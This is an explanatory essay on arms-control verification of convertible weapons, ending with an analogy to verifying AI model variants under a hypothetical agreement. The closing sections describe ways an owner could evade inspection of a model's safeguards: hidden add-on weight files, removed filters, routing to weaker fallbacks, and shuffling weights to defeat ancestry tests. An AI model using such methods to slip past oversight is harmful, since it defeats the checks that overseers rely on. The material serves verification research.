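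New START normally forbade keeping nuclear and non-nuclear heavy bombers at the same base, but it made an exception for a type if its owner had converted only some of the aircraft. US negotiators told the Russians that the United States would use the exception for the B-52H. Two B-52Hs could then stand on the same American base, one counting towards the limits and the other not.

Paint was enough to mark an eliminated mobile launcher because the other side had already had the chance to inspect the launcher and confirm its elimination. After completing the full elimination procedure, the owner could use the vehicle's chassis for other purposes. If the vehicle stayed at a declared site, its paint scheme had to be different enough for satellites to recognise.

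In other cases the treaties set a lower standard for the external sign than SALT II would have. The owner did not have to make it visible to satellites or display the item for them, but inspectors on the ground had to be able to see it. The START I commentary explains that the owner also chose the features, subject to an "implicit obligation" that they be meaningful. The owner knew its own equipment best and had good reason to choose a convincing feature, because an unconvincing one could have left its other bombers in the cruise missile count.

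### From declaration to inspection

A difference between two versions helps tell them apart only if both sides agree in advance what to look for. Under New START, each side first declared its missiles, launchers and bombers, including the bombers' distinguishing features, in a database it gave the other within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force. Both sides then updated their databases every six months and reported most changes within five days. The New START commentary notes that a side could receive an entry without agreeing with it.

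Each side had to provide photographs at the same time as the database, except of weapons already photographed under START I. For weapons with distinguishing features, the owner later supplied a separate picture of each one. Inspectors compared the picture with the real thing, could ask for a retake if it was poor, and attached the pictures to their report. This gave later teams a record of what the feature looked like when both sides first examined it.

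That first examination took place at an exhibition, which the owner held for each new type or variant and for the first item of a type that it converted. The owner chose the time and place, and there was no annual quota. Inspectors looked at the declared features, took measurements and recorded the results. They could also compare a converted weapon, where applicable, with an unconverted one. The Russian RS-24 mobile missile and the American B-2A bomber had not been exhibited under START I, so they needed exhibitions before inspections could start.

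Inspectors used the features shown at an exhibition to classify every later item of the same kind. The United States, for example, was converting all its B-1B bombers to non-nuclear weapons and had a year to exhibit the features that marked a converted aircraft. Once inspectors had recorded those features, any B-1B that had them belonged to the non-nuclear category, even if the Air Force had converted it before the exhibition.

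Features identify a kind of weapon but not an individual one. New START therefore required a unique identifier, made up of letters and numbers, on every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty. The owner chose how to apply it and how large to make it, provided inspectors could read it from where their escorts put them, but could not change it afterward. The United States planned to use its bombers' existing tail numbers. If a missile was inside a canister or silo, the owner had to repeat the identifier on the canister or at the launcher so that it could be read without removing the missile.

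Each side could then carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors confirmed a missile's type by looking at it and measuring it at the same points as during the exhibition. If an object was covered, they first measured the cover. If the cover was large enough to hide a treaty item, the escorts uncovered part of the object, then the rest only if doubt remained, so the inspectors saw no more than they needed to.

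Checks on the B-1B were to continue even after the whole fleet was no longer counted. Russia could visit either of two bases once a year and choose up to three aircraft to inspect. The Americans would supply the tail numbers, partly so that inspectors didn't choose the same aircraft again by accident. If a base had 30 converted bombers and the owner had secretly refitted three of them for nuclear weapons, three random picks would include at least one refitted aircraft 28% of the time. Over five annual visits, the chance would rise to 81% if inspectors chose at random from all 30 each time, and to 89% if they used the tail numbers to avoid repeats. Both figures assume that the same three aircraft stay refitted and that inspectors would recognise the refit. An owner who expected inspectors never to return to an aircraft could refit only those already inspected, so a sensible team would repeat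 some of its choices.

Doubts that an inspection could not settle went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for compliance questions. START I had a similar body. The commission met in private at least twice a year, unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Either side could call a session or add a question to the agenda, for example if it found the other's distinguishing features unconvincing. The commission had no neutral member to rule on complaints, so both governments had to agree before one was settled.

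## What happened when no difference was visible, or a conversion could be undone?

The exception for visible differences didn't help with the Tupolev-22M, a Soviet medium bomber that NATO called the Backfire, because the dispute was about its range, which nobody can judge reliably from the outside of an aircraft. If the Backfire could reach the United States, it belonged under the limits with the heavy bombers. Otherwise it was a weapon for Europe and the nearby seas, and the strategic treaties did not limit such weapons.

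### The Backfire

After a prototype of the Backfire bomber appeared at Kazan in 1970, American analysts first estimated its maximum range at 4,775 to 5,200 nautical miles, enough to fly between continents. Croker (1980), a US Air Force colonel, adds in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* that the first version fell short of this range and that a redesign improved it. Range also depends on altitude, speed, load and whether the aircraft refuels in flight. Senator Henry Jackson wanted about 50 Backfires counted because their crews could at least reach the United States on a one-way mission.

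American officials disagreed about whether to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber. Henry Kissinger told the US delegation to drop the subject in 1973 and told reporters in 1974 that the Backfire would not count, but then let the delegation raise it. The US government gave its negotiators estimates of how far the Backfire could fly without refuelling, because American bombers relied heavily on tankers and it wanted to keep those tankers out of the talks. The CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency disagreed about the estimates, which convinced the chief negotiator, U. Alexis Johnson, that he had a weak case. By May 1975 the working group on definitions had become so acrimonious that Johnson ordered his delegation to stop trying to define "heavy bomber". Shortly before the 1979 summit, the United States conceded that the Backfire would not count, and SALT II left it off the list of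 heavy bombers.

The same disagreement came up again in START I. According to the US government's commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the treaty excluded the Backfire. In return, the Soviet Union promised in a separate declaration not to give the aircraft an intercontinental capability by any means, including in-flight refuelling equipment, and to have no more than 300 in the air force and 200 in the navy. The combined limit of 500 aircraft equalled 31% of the 1,600 missiles and bombers that START I allowed each side.

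The declaration was "politically binding", which the commentary distinguishes from legally binding. International law does not govern a politically binding promise, and there are no rules for checking it, changing it or withdrawing from it. A state that breaks such a promise can expect "an appropriate political response", which could take almost any form.

The ceiling was easier to check than the promise about range. Satellites could count parked Backfires, and the ceiling applied to every one of them, so nobody had to determine what the aircraft could do before counting it. Checking the promise about range required answering the question that Johnson's working group had failed to answer.

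### Nuclear cruise missiles at sea

Sea-launched cruise missiles were harder still, because neither their number nor their type was easy to see. They were small, almost any ship could carry them, and the nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. Moscow wanted to limit the nuclear ones and thought inspectors could verify a limit, but Washington was ahead in deploying both versions and felt no urgency. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter and von Hippel, 1990) explains that Washington considered a limit unverifiable because a state could make, store and deploy such small missiles inconspicuously. The US Navy also refused to let Soviet officials inspect its ships or to reveal which of them carried nuclear weapons, a sensitive subject in many foreign ports.

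The Soviet government tried to break the deadlock with a demonstration. On 5 July 1989 it let American physicists bring radiation detectors aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had organised the visit. According to Fetter and von Hippel, neither government had ever knowingly let outsiders so close to one of its warheads with a high-resolution gamma-ray detector. (The *Slava* later became the *Moskva*, which now lies at the bottom of the same sea, as Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) mentions.)

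The method relies on the radioactivity of warhead material. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detector that measures energy precisely can identify the isotope. The Soviet hosts told the visitors that the ship had one nuclear missile, in the forward outer launcher on the starboard side. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the team placed a germanium detector on that launch tube, about 73 centimetres from the warhead, and recorded for 24 minutes in all. The detector registered 393 gamma rays a second there, 36 on the empty tube next to it, and 11 on the deck about 30 metres away. The energies included those of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of nuclear weapons.

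This worked only at close range. Fetter and colleagues calculated that ten minutes of measurement could have identified the two materials from about 4 metres above the warhead. From the side of the tube, the distance fell to 3 metres for plutonium and 1.5 for uranium-235. Looking for extra radiation without measuring its energy was less dependable. The natural background on the ship varied by about a factor of two over 30 metres, which limited the range of this method to between 2 and 5 metres, and a bigger detector would not have helped. Inspectors using it could also have mistaken depleted-uranium ammunition for a warhead.

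*The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes how a Soviet team flew two helicopters past the ship with detectors for the neutrons that plutonium in a warhead gives off. The team divided the ship's length into ten zones and compared each reading with a threshold set three standard deviations above the expected background. At about 30 metres, the zone containing the loaded launcher gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it gave 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. Both passes picked the correct zone and needed no more than ten seconds over it. Another Soviet group, using a different kind of detector on a passing landing ship, did not detect the warhead.

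The test conditions were favourable. The launcher stood in the open above the deck with no shielding, and the American team knew in advance where the warhead was. The comparison was with an empty tube, so nobody tested whether the instruments could pick out one nuclear missile among 15 conventional ones. Belyaev and colleagues did not address concealment. They wrote that the same equipment had detected nuclear weapons on American ships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, but the US Navy's policy was neither to confirm nor to deny such reports.

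Fetter and colleagues considered two ways of cheating. A layer of tungsten inside the launch tube would have hidden the warhead, but inspectors could have discovered the tungsten by looking inside or by checking whether gamma rays passed through the tube. A crew could also, in theory, take out the warhead, put it in a shielded box during the inspection and reinstall it later. Fetter and colleagues did not think this credible for American missiles, because removing and reinstalling the warhead would seriously reduce the missile's reliability, but they knew little about Soviet missiles.

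Governments might also fear that such a measurement would reveal how a warhead is built. To test this, Fetter and colleagues tried to reconstruct the design from their data. Plutonium masses from 3 to 6 kilograms fitted the data well if they adjusted the other parts of the design to match, so they concluded that the measurements showed no sensitive design details. They did learn that Soviet weapons makers had reused uranium from reactors, because the warhead contained an isotope that forms in reactors. A government that objected even to this could insist on an instrument that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy.

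The demonstration addressed only part of the American objection. A detector on a launch tube cannot detect missiles in a warehouse, and the US Navy still did not want inspectors on its ships. In September 1989, two months after the experiment, the two governments agreed to take the issue out of the main START negotiations.

The two sides ended up making matching political declarations. Every year, each side would announce the maximum number of long-range nuclear cruise missiles it planned to have at sea in each of the next five years, and that number could never exceed 880. The ceiling covered missiles on board ships and submarines but not those in storage, and it was higher than any existing or planned American inventory. According to the US commentary, Washington rejected limits in the treaty because they were "inherently unverifiable" and because it did not regard these missiles as strategic.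 Washington offered to reconsider if someone found an effective way to verify limits, but the commentary reports that nobody had.

Within months the declarations hardly mattered, because both sides expected to declare zero. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take its tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and Mikhail Gorbachev followed in October. The missiles were removed through political decisions, which verification could not have achieved, and either government could have put them back.

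### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory that assembled the SS-20, at Votkinsk in the Urals, also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. This was awkward because, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the two missiles had physically similar first stages and left the plant in canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage of the SS-20 was 2.87 metres long, compared with 3.07 metres for the SS-25.

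The rockets differed by 20 centimetres, but a closed canister hid the difference. Soviet negotiators proposed letting American inspectors weigh, measure and image any railcar big and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Up to 30 inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its gates around the clock for up to 13 years, though they could not go in. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened.

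The openings alone would have been a weak check. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles a year and four had been SS-20s, eight random openings would have found at least one only 35% of the time. Imaging every railcar removed most of the risk of missing an SS-20, and the inspectors could still open a canister if an image left doubt.

Getting the imaging to work took far longer than the treaty's drafters had presumably hoped. The first American team arrived in July 1988, but in February 1990 Soviet officials were still objecting to the magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety of CargoScan, the American X-ray system. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side refused to let it through the scanner. The Americans kept it under watch, by agreement, in a building on their compound for eight days while both governments reviewed the problem.

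On 9 March the Soviet side announced that the railcar was leaving. According to the same history, the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the United States had been denied its treaty rights and asked for the canister to be opened. The Soviet side allowed it. Two more missiles then left with only a manual inspection, despite American objections. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. By the end of the month the scanner was imaging railcars.

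Three missiles got past the scanner, but the Americans had opened one, measured all three and knew exactly what they had missed. The dispute was over one machine at one gate, so technicians could resolve it within weeks. Both governments had also already accepted in principle that inspectors could look through the canister wall. None of these checks would have detected an SS-20 assembled at another factory, because permanent monitoring was allowed at only one plant in each country.

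### Aegis Ashore

An X-ray that can show an extra 20 centimetres of rocket cannot show what a launcher's computer will do. This became the problem with Aegis Ashore, the missile defence system that the United States built in Romania and later in Poland. Each site has a launcher for 24 SM-3 interceptors, meant to destroy incoming ballistic missiles. The launcher is a land version of the Mark 41, which American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The INF Treaty allowed ground-launched interceptors and sea-launched Tomahawks, but not ground-launched Tomahawks.

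Russia argued that the launchers could fire Tomahawks and therefore violated the treaty. In April 2017, its foreign ministry called the launchers in Romania a grave violation, as the Arms Control Association reported. Mark 41 launchers on ships could hold Tomahawks, and Moscow saw no reason to believe that the same kind of launcher on land could not.

Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, answered in 2015 that Aegis Ashore "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser" but lacked the necessary software, fire control hardware and support equipment (Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*). A State Department fact sheet, reproduced in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*, acknowledged that the land and ship versions shared some structural components but said the land version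 was "not the same launcher". It added that the basing agreements with Romania and Poland specified a defensive purpose, and that nobody had tested Aegis Ashore with a banned missile.

The last point was the strongest legally. The INF Treaty had its own type rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out. Once a party had tested one launcher with a banned missile, "all launchers of that type" counted as tested. Without such a test, the launchers in Romania did not count, however capable they might be. Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday’s US Missile Launch, Explained* (2019) accepts this reading and says the Russian charge was legally unfounded. But it adds that without some way to look inside Aegis Ashore, Russia had only an American promise that the software was missing. The software may well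 have been missing, but a Russian officer looking at the launcher from outside the fence could not have known, and a later update could have supplied it.

The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile that it said broke the treaty. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 launcher, apparently bolted to a trailer, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists said the Aegis Ashore sites used the same type of launcher. A Pentagon spokesperson told Janes that the system tested was not the same as Aegis Ashore.

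If the treaty had still been in force, a single test would have made the Romanian launchers illegal if they were the same type as the trailer's, whatever software they ran. If they were a different type, the test would have proved nothing about them. Russia emphasised the shared hardware, while the United States emphasised the missing software and equipment, and the treaty had no agreed measurements to settle whether the launchers were separate types. Almost the same dispute would arise over two AI models with the same weights but different filters.

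In October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered mutual inspections that would have included the Aegis Ashore launchers. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) describes the wider Russian proposal, under which neither side would deploy intermediate-range missiles. The United States and its allies had rejected the original version almost immediately, and Russia abandoned its moratorium in 2025. Inspections might have answered the question about software, at least on the day of the visit. The Federation of American Scientists doubted that any amount of openness would have satisfied Putin, who seemed to object mainly to there being missile defences in Europe at all.

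### START II and the way back to a nuclear role

START II, which the two countries signed in January 1993 but which never took effect, took a different and unusually explicit approach to bombers that could switch roles. It allowed each side to move up to 100 heavy bombers to conventional missions "without any conversion procedures", in the words of the official *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), so neither side had to remove or disable anything. The bombers would stop counting towards START II's warhead limits but would still count under START I. Aircraft that had ever counted as carriers of long-range nuclear cruise missiles were not eligible.

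The treaty restricted how the owner could use these bombers. The owner had to keep them at separate bases, at least 100 kilometres from any store of nuclear weapons for bombers. It could not use them in nuclear missions or exercises, and their crews could not train for such missions. If only some aircraft of a type changed role, those aircraft needed a difference that satellites could see. The difference did not have to be functional, so it could be less than START I required of "distinguishable" aircraft.

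An owner could return a bomber to its nuclear role after 90 days' notice, but only once. The bomber then counted with its full nuclear load and could never become exempt again. It also needed another visible mark. Inspectors might therefore have had to tell apart three groups of otherwise identical bombers: those that had always been nuclear, those now in a conventional role, and those that had returned to a nuclear role.

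The Americans wanted this right for the B-1. They planned to give it a conventional role but keep the option of making it nuclear again when the B-52H retired. START II let them keep that option openly. Russia would only have had to believe that it would see signs of a return to the nuclear role in time to respond, not that a B-1 was incapable of nuclear missions. A country that intended to cheat could have ignored the notice period, but it would still have had to move weapons or aircraft and retrain crews, which takes time and is hard to hide completely.

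START II was much stricter about missile silos than about bombers. Russia could reuse 90 silos of its largest missile, the SS-18, for a smaller one, but only after pouring five metres of concrete into the bottom of each and fitting a ring at the top that was too narrow for an SS-18. According to the official analysis, these changes would be "extremely difficult and time-consuming to reverse". For a bomber, the two governments accepted a visible mark. Bombers were slower weapons and useful in conventional wars, so neither side had much interest in wrecking them.

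The United States later ended the B-1B's nuclear role by physically converting the aircraft. The Air Force welded a sleeve into the attachment points for cruise missile pylons so the pylons no longer fit, and removed cable connectors that nuclear weapons needed. Because it converted the whole fleet, no nuclear B-1Bs would remain to be confused with the converted ones. The B-52H was more difficult because the Air Force converted only part of that fleet.

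### Trident tubes and B-52Hs

New START's limits took effect on 5 February 2018. Russia announced that it had met them and complained that the United States had done so partly through conversions that Russia could not confirm. The complaint covered 56 launch tubes for Trident missiles and 41 B-52H bombers. New START capped each side at 800 launchers and bombers, deployed and non-deployed combined, so the 97 disputed items equalled 12% of that cap.

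The 56 tubes were on 14 submarines, four on each. The US Navy had apparently removed the gas generators, which push a missile out of its tube, and bolted the tube covers shut. The details about the bombers come from a letter Russia sent the United States in 2018, which The Wall Street Journal later published and TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* quotes. According to the letter, American technicians had removed a switch that enables nuclear weapons by code, an interconnection box and some cable connectors, then covered the switch's place with a plate and capped the loose wires.

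Russia objected that the United States could undo the conversions. The United States did not dispute that the tubes could be restored. It replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the converted weapons stayed converted for as long as the treaty lasted.

Each side could find support in the treaty's text. A launcher or bomber stopped counting once a conversion had rendered it "incapable" of using the nuclear weapons in question. The owner had to carry out the conversion in a way that let the other side confirm the result. If the procedure was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to convince the other side.

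Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, examined the complaint in April 2018 and at first thought that Russia probably had a point. He saw a tube that could take a missile again after some work as an empty launcher, which should still count. If the Americans wanted the tubes out of the total, they could pour concrete into them or do something similar. He objected less to the bomber conversion. He wrote that no bomber conversion is truly irreversible, and that this one seemed to involve mainly a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to the aircraft.

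Podvig then corrected himself after a reader pointed him to the relevant pages of the treaty's protocol. The protocol listed several ways to convert a submarine's launch tube and let the owner use any of them. One was to make the tube too short or too narrow for the owner's smallest submarine missile. Another was to remove launch equipment such as the gas generator, as the Americans had done. Podvig concluded that the Russian case was weaker than he had thought, though he still thought it had some merit. As he understood it, the procedures were so simple partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

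The correction separates two questions that the complaint had combined. The first is whether the United States had followed a permitted procedure for the tubes, and it seems that it had. The second is whether Russia could confirm that the result met the treaty's purpose. On this, the negotiators had written a requirement without deciding who would judge whether it was met. They could have avoided much of the trouble by stating how long a conversion should take to undo, or by agreeing that some conversions were reversible and setting a notice period, as START II had.

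Russia also complained about four silos that the United States called "training silos" and left out of its declarations. The United States had declared them as training launchers under START I, but New START counted only "full-scale" training launchers, and it argued that a replica that could not launch a missile was not full-scale. Podvig mostly agreed, but thought the United States should show what had changed. One of the bases had once offered public tours of its training silo, so a visit would have been easy to arrange.

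In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but they never issued one. Russian officials then hardened their position and said they would discuss extending New START only if the United States returned to full compliance. The two sides extended the treaty for five years in 2021 with the dispute unresolved.

### After New START

Inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Scappatura and Tanter (2026) note in *After New START* that Russia had been dissatisfied with the conversions for almost five years before the suspension, but they give more weight to the war in Ukraine. Washington had defended reversible conversions by arguing that inspectors could always come back and look. The suspension undercut that defence because inspectors could no longer return.

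New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but this would not have brought back inspections. Donald Trump said in October 2025 that the offer sounded like a good idea, and in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." After it expired, the United States no longer had a legal reason to keep part of its B-52H fleet conventional.

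The Air Force converted 41 B-52Hs between 2015 and early 2017. Of these, 30 are in the active fleet, ten are in long-term storage in Arizona, and one was lost in an accident. Reports give the number of converted aircraft as 41 or 30, depending on whether they count only the active fleet. Russia complained about all 41. Current plans mostly concern the 30 active aircraft, and restoring them would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs in service from 46 to 76.

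A US law of December 2024 authorises the Air Force to do this. According to Scappatura and Tanter, the law requires work to begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and end by the close of 2029, but leaves the decision to the administration. TWZ also reports that the law does not compel the Air Force to act, but says it gave no indication of timing, which conflicts with the dates Scappatura and Tanter quote from it. Soon after the treaty expired, Air Force Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could convert the entire fleet "if directed by the President". The government had announced no specific plan to do so.

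The Air Force put the cost at about $4.5 million for roughly 30 aircraft, or $150,000 each. An official in its B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy". Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected it to cost a great deal. But the official estimate is less than half the $365,000 per aircraft that the Air Force once planned to spend on strakelets, even without adjusting for inflation. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, praised the partial conversion as a hedge against an uncertain future. Russia had made a similar point in 2018, but as a criticism.

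The immediate military effect would probably be proportionally smaller than the increase from 46 aircraft to 76. At 20 nuclear cruise missiles each, the 46 aircraft can already carry 920, but Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of about 500 such missiles for the whole B-52 force. Until the United States builds or brings back more missiles, reconversion would spread the same number over more aircraft.

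For now, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a pair of antennas on the rear fuselage that conventional ones lack, according to TWZ. Without inspections, Russia can look for the antennas but has no agreed way to check that the wiring inside matches them.

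## When are two AI models the same type, and when are they different variants?

Under New START, a missile became a new type if the length or diameter of its first stage changed by more than 3%. No single measurement can distinguish types of AI models in this way. Rounding a model's weights can change almost all of them without doing harm, and an operator can remove a safeguard without changing any weights. The parties to an agreement would therefore have to specify which changes matter.

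### Ways a deployed system can differ from its declared version

| Change | What happens | Do the weights change? | Can safety behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Software rounds each weight to fewer bits | Almost all of them, slightly | Yes, though usually not by much |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model further on new examples | Yes, often slightly | Yes, in either direction |
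| Add-on weight file | The server loads a small extra file that adjusts the model as it runs | Not in the original file | Yes, as with fine-tuning |
| Merging | The developer averages the weights of two or more related models | Yes | Yes, if one of the models has weak safeguards |
| Distillation | The developer trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers | The second model has its own weights | Yes, since it may learn the skills without the refusals |
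| System prompt | The operator puts standing instructions before every conversation | No | Yes |
| External filters | The operator adds, loosens or removes them | No | Yes |
| Routing | Software sends some requests to a different model | No, but different weights produce the answer | Yes, for those requests |

Add-on files are easy to overlook. The usual kind is made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one layer of a model has a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer leaves W unchanged and trains two thinner tables, B and A, and the server uses W + BA in place of W. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The owner in the hypothetical agreement could therefore keep R as a small file next to S and load it for selected users. An inspector who checked only the main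 file would find S as declared and miss R.

In April 2025, Meta used the name Llama 4 Maverick for two different sets of weights. It advertised a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. Meta stated in small print that the score belonged to an experimental chat version tuned for conversation. The weights it released for download were different. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its own policies. A few days later, LMArena ranked the downloadable version at about 32nd.

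Nobody has suggested that the experimental Maverick had weaker safeguards, but anyone who thought the leaderboard ranked the released model was relying on a false origin claim. Outsiders caught the difference quickly because they had the public download as a reference copy, and because the leaderboard version gave noticeably longer answers with many emojis. An inspector dealing with a secret model would have neither advantage.

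### One model sold as several products

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the clearest current example of variants that differ only in their safeguards. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, it described three configurations of one model. Fable had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. Mythos, for cyber defenders, came without the cyber safeguards. A planned version for biologists would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A cap on variants with weakened cyber safeguards would count Mythos but not the biologists' version, so a treaty would have to name specific safeguards instead of just referring to a model "with safeguards".

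For version 5.1, paddo quotes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) as saying that Fable and Mythos have identical weights. For version 5.2, Anthropic calls them "the same underlying model", a looser phrase that would be literally true even if one of them had an add-on file.

The product name also does not determine which weights answer a request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for software developers, the two models have separate identifiers but the same specifications. When a classifier declines a request to Fable, a developer can have another model of their choice retry it automatically. Two customers who use the same identifier may therefore get answers from different models.

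Routing can also make a system less safe in some respects. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against automated attackers with its production safeguards on. In the results that paddo quotes, 64% of one attacker's requests went to a fallback model, and all of its successful attacks came from the fallback's answers rather than the 2,826 that Fable gave directly. Anthropic concluded that Fable with its fallbacks measured slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. The filters kept the strongest model away from dangerous work, as Anthropic intended, but an inspector who ranked the two products by how often they refuse could get the order wrong.

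People can also benefit from a restricted variant without being able to talk to it. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to all its enterprise customers. Under the hypothetical cap, servers running R for such a product would presumably count too, even if the public saw only the finished scan.

### Six definitions of "the same model"

The agreement needs a definition under which Q is the same as S, provided Q's safeguards survive the rounding, while R and an unfiltered S are each different from S. None of the obvious definitions does this reliably.

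| Definition of "same" | S and Q | S and R | S with and without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cryptographic hash | Different | Different | Same |
| Small distance between weights | Possibly different | Probably the same | Same |
| Common ancestry | Same | Same | Same |
| Similar behaviour on ordinary requests | Same | Same | Same |
| Similar behaviour on dangerous requests | Same, if the safeguards survive | Different | Different |
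| Small share of training compute spent on the change | Same | Same | Same |

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. Matching hashes are therefore excellent evidence that two files are identical, but hashes that don't match give no indication of how much the files differ. Q's hash differs from S's as much as an unrelated model's would. Even saving the same weights in a different order changes the hash.

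The owner could avoid this problem by declaring a separate hash for each permitted version. To confirm that Q was made from S, the inspector could apply the declared rounding procedure to S and check whether the result has Q's hash. This works only if the procedure gives exactly the same result every time. Someone must also test whether the safeguards still work in Q. Hashes would also have to cover add-on files, system prompts and filter settings, because changes to these can remove S's safeguards without changing its main file.

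Measuring the distance between models' weights avoids the all-or-nothing result but can put the variants in the wrong order. Suppose a model's weights have a typical size of 1, and simple 4-bit rounding spaces its 16 permitted values evenly from −3 to 3. The gaps are then 0.4 wide, which makes the typical rounding error about 0.12. If light fine-tuning moves a typical weight by 0.01, the rounded model Q is about twelve times as far from S as the fine-tuned model R is. Better rounding methods shrink the error, but the distance still doesn't measure how the changes affect the model's behavior.

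An owner can also make the distance between two equivalent models as large as the distance between two unrelated models. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer. If the owner shuffles the units and moves their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the model gives the same answers as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's.

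### Testing ancestry from the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use the same shuffling in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models share an ancestor. Their starting hypothesis is that the models are unrelated, meaning that each was trained from its own set of random weights. Those random weights give hidden units no meaningful order, and ordinary training treats every unit alike. Unit 5 of one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 5 of an unrelated model than to resemble any of that model's other units. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 5 began as unit 5 of the original and usually still resembles it somewhat.

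The basic version of the test measures how close the two models' weights are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again each time. Each shuffled copy is as likely as the original to have come out of training, so if the models are unrelated, the original order should be no more likely than any shuffled order to give the closest match. If k of T shuffles bring the models at least as close as the original order, the p-value is (k + 1) / (T + 1). This is the exact probability that unrelated models would give a match at least this good, whatever data the developers used. But 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 1 in 100, and more shuffles take more computing.

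Zhu and colleagues therefore use a faster version:

1. Pair each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other, choosing the pairs so that their weights or signals are as similar as possible overall.
2. Compare the positions of the paired units. If d is the difference in position for each pair and h is the number of units, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). It is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart in the same position, and close to 0 if the pairing is random.
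3. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the model's layers.

They tried this test on 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, as expected by chance. Because the p-values are exact, the inspector can set the rate of false alarms in advance. With a cut-off of one in a million, about one unrelated pair in a million would be wrongly flagged as related. For this guarantee to hold, only one of the two models needs to have been trained in the ordinary way, so an inspector would not need to trust the other side's account of how it made the second.

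The test still worked after heavy fine-tuning. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made by training Llama 2 on 750 billion more tokens (pieces of text), or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, yet its p-value was still too small to represent. The test also works on larger models, and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

A cheat could beat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which takes almost no computing. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version for that case. In many current models, each hidden unit produces two signals, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies them together. An owner who shuffles one set must shuffle the other in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The second test pairs the two models' units by their gate signals, then separately by their up signals. If the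 models are related, the two pairings match because both recover the same shuffle; otherwise, the pairings have nothing in common.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores on the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values, and it gave almost zero for every related pair. To simulate a determined attempt to evade the test, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned descendant of Llama 2 and retrained one block of hidden units from scratch at double the width, repeating the experiment for each of its 32 layers. The test detected the relationship every time. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts to see whether the test would wrongly treat them as related. They recorded four scores during that training, the lowest of which was 0.027, so a 5% cut-off would have produced one false alarm and a 1% cut-off none.

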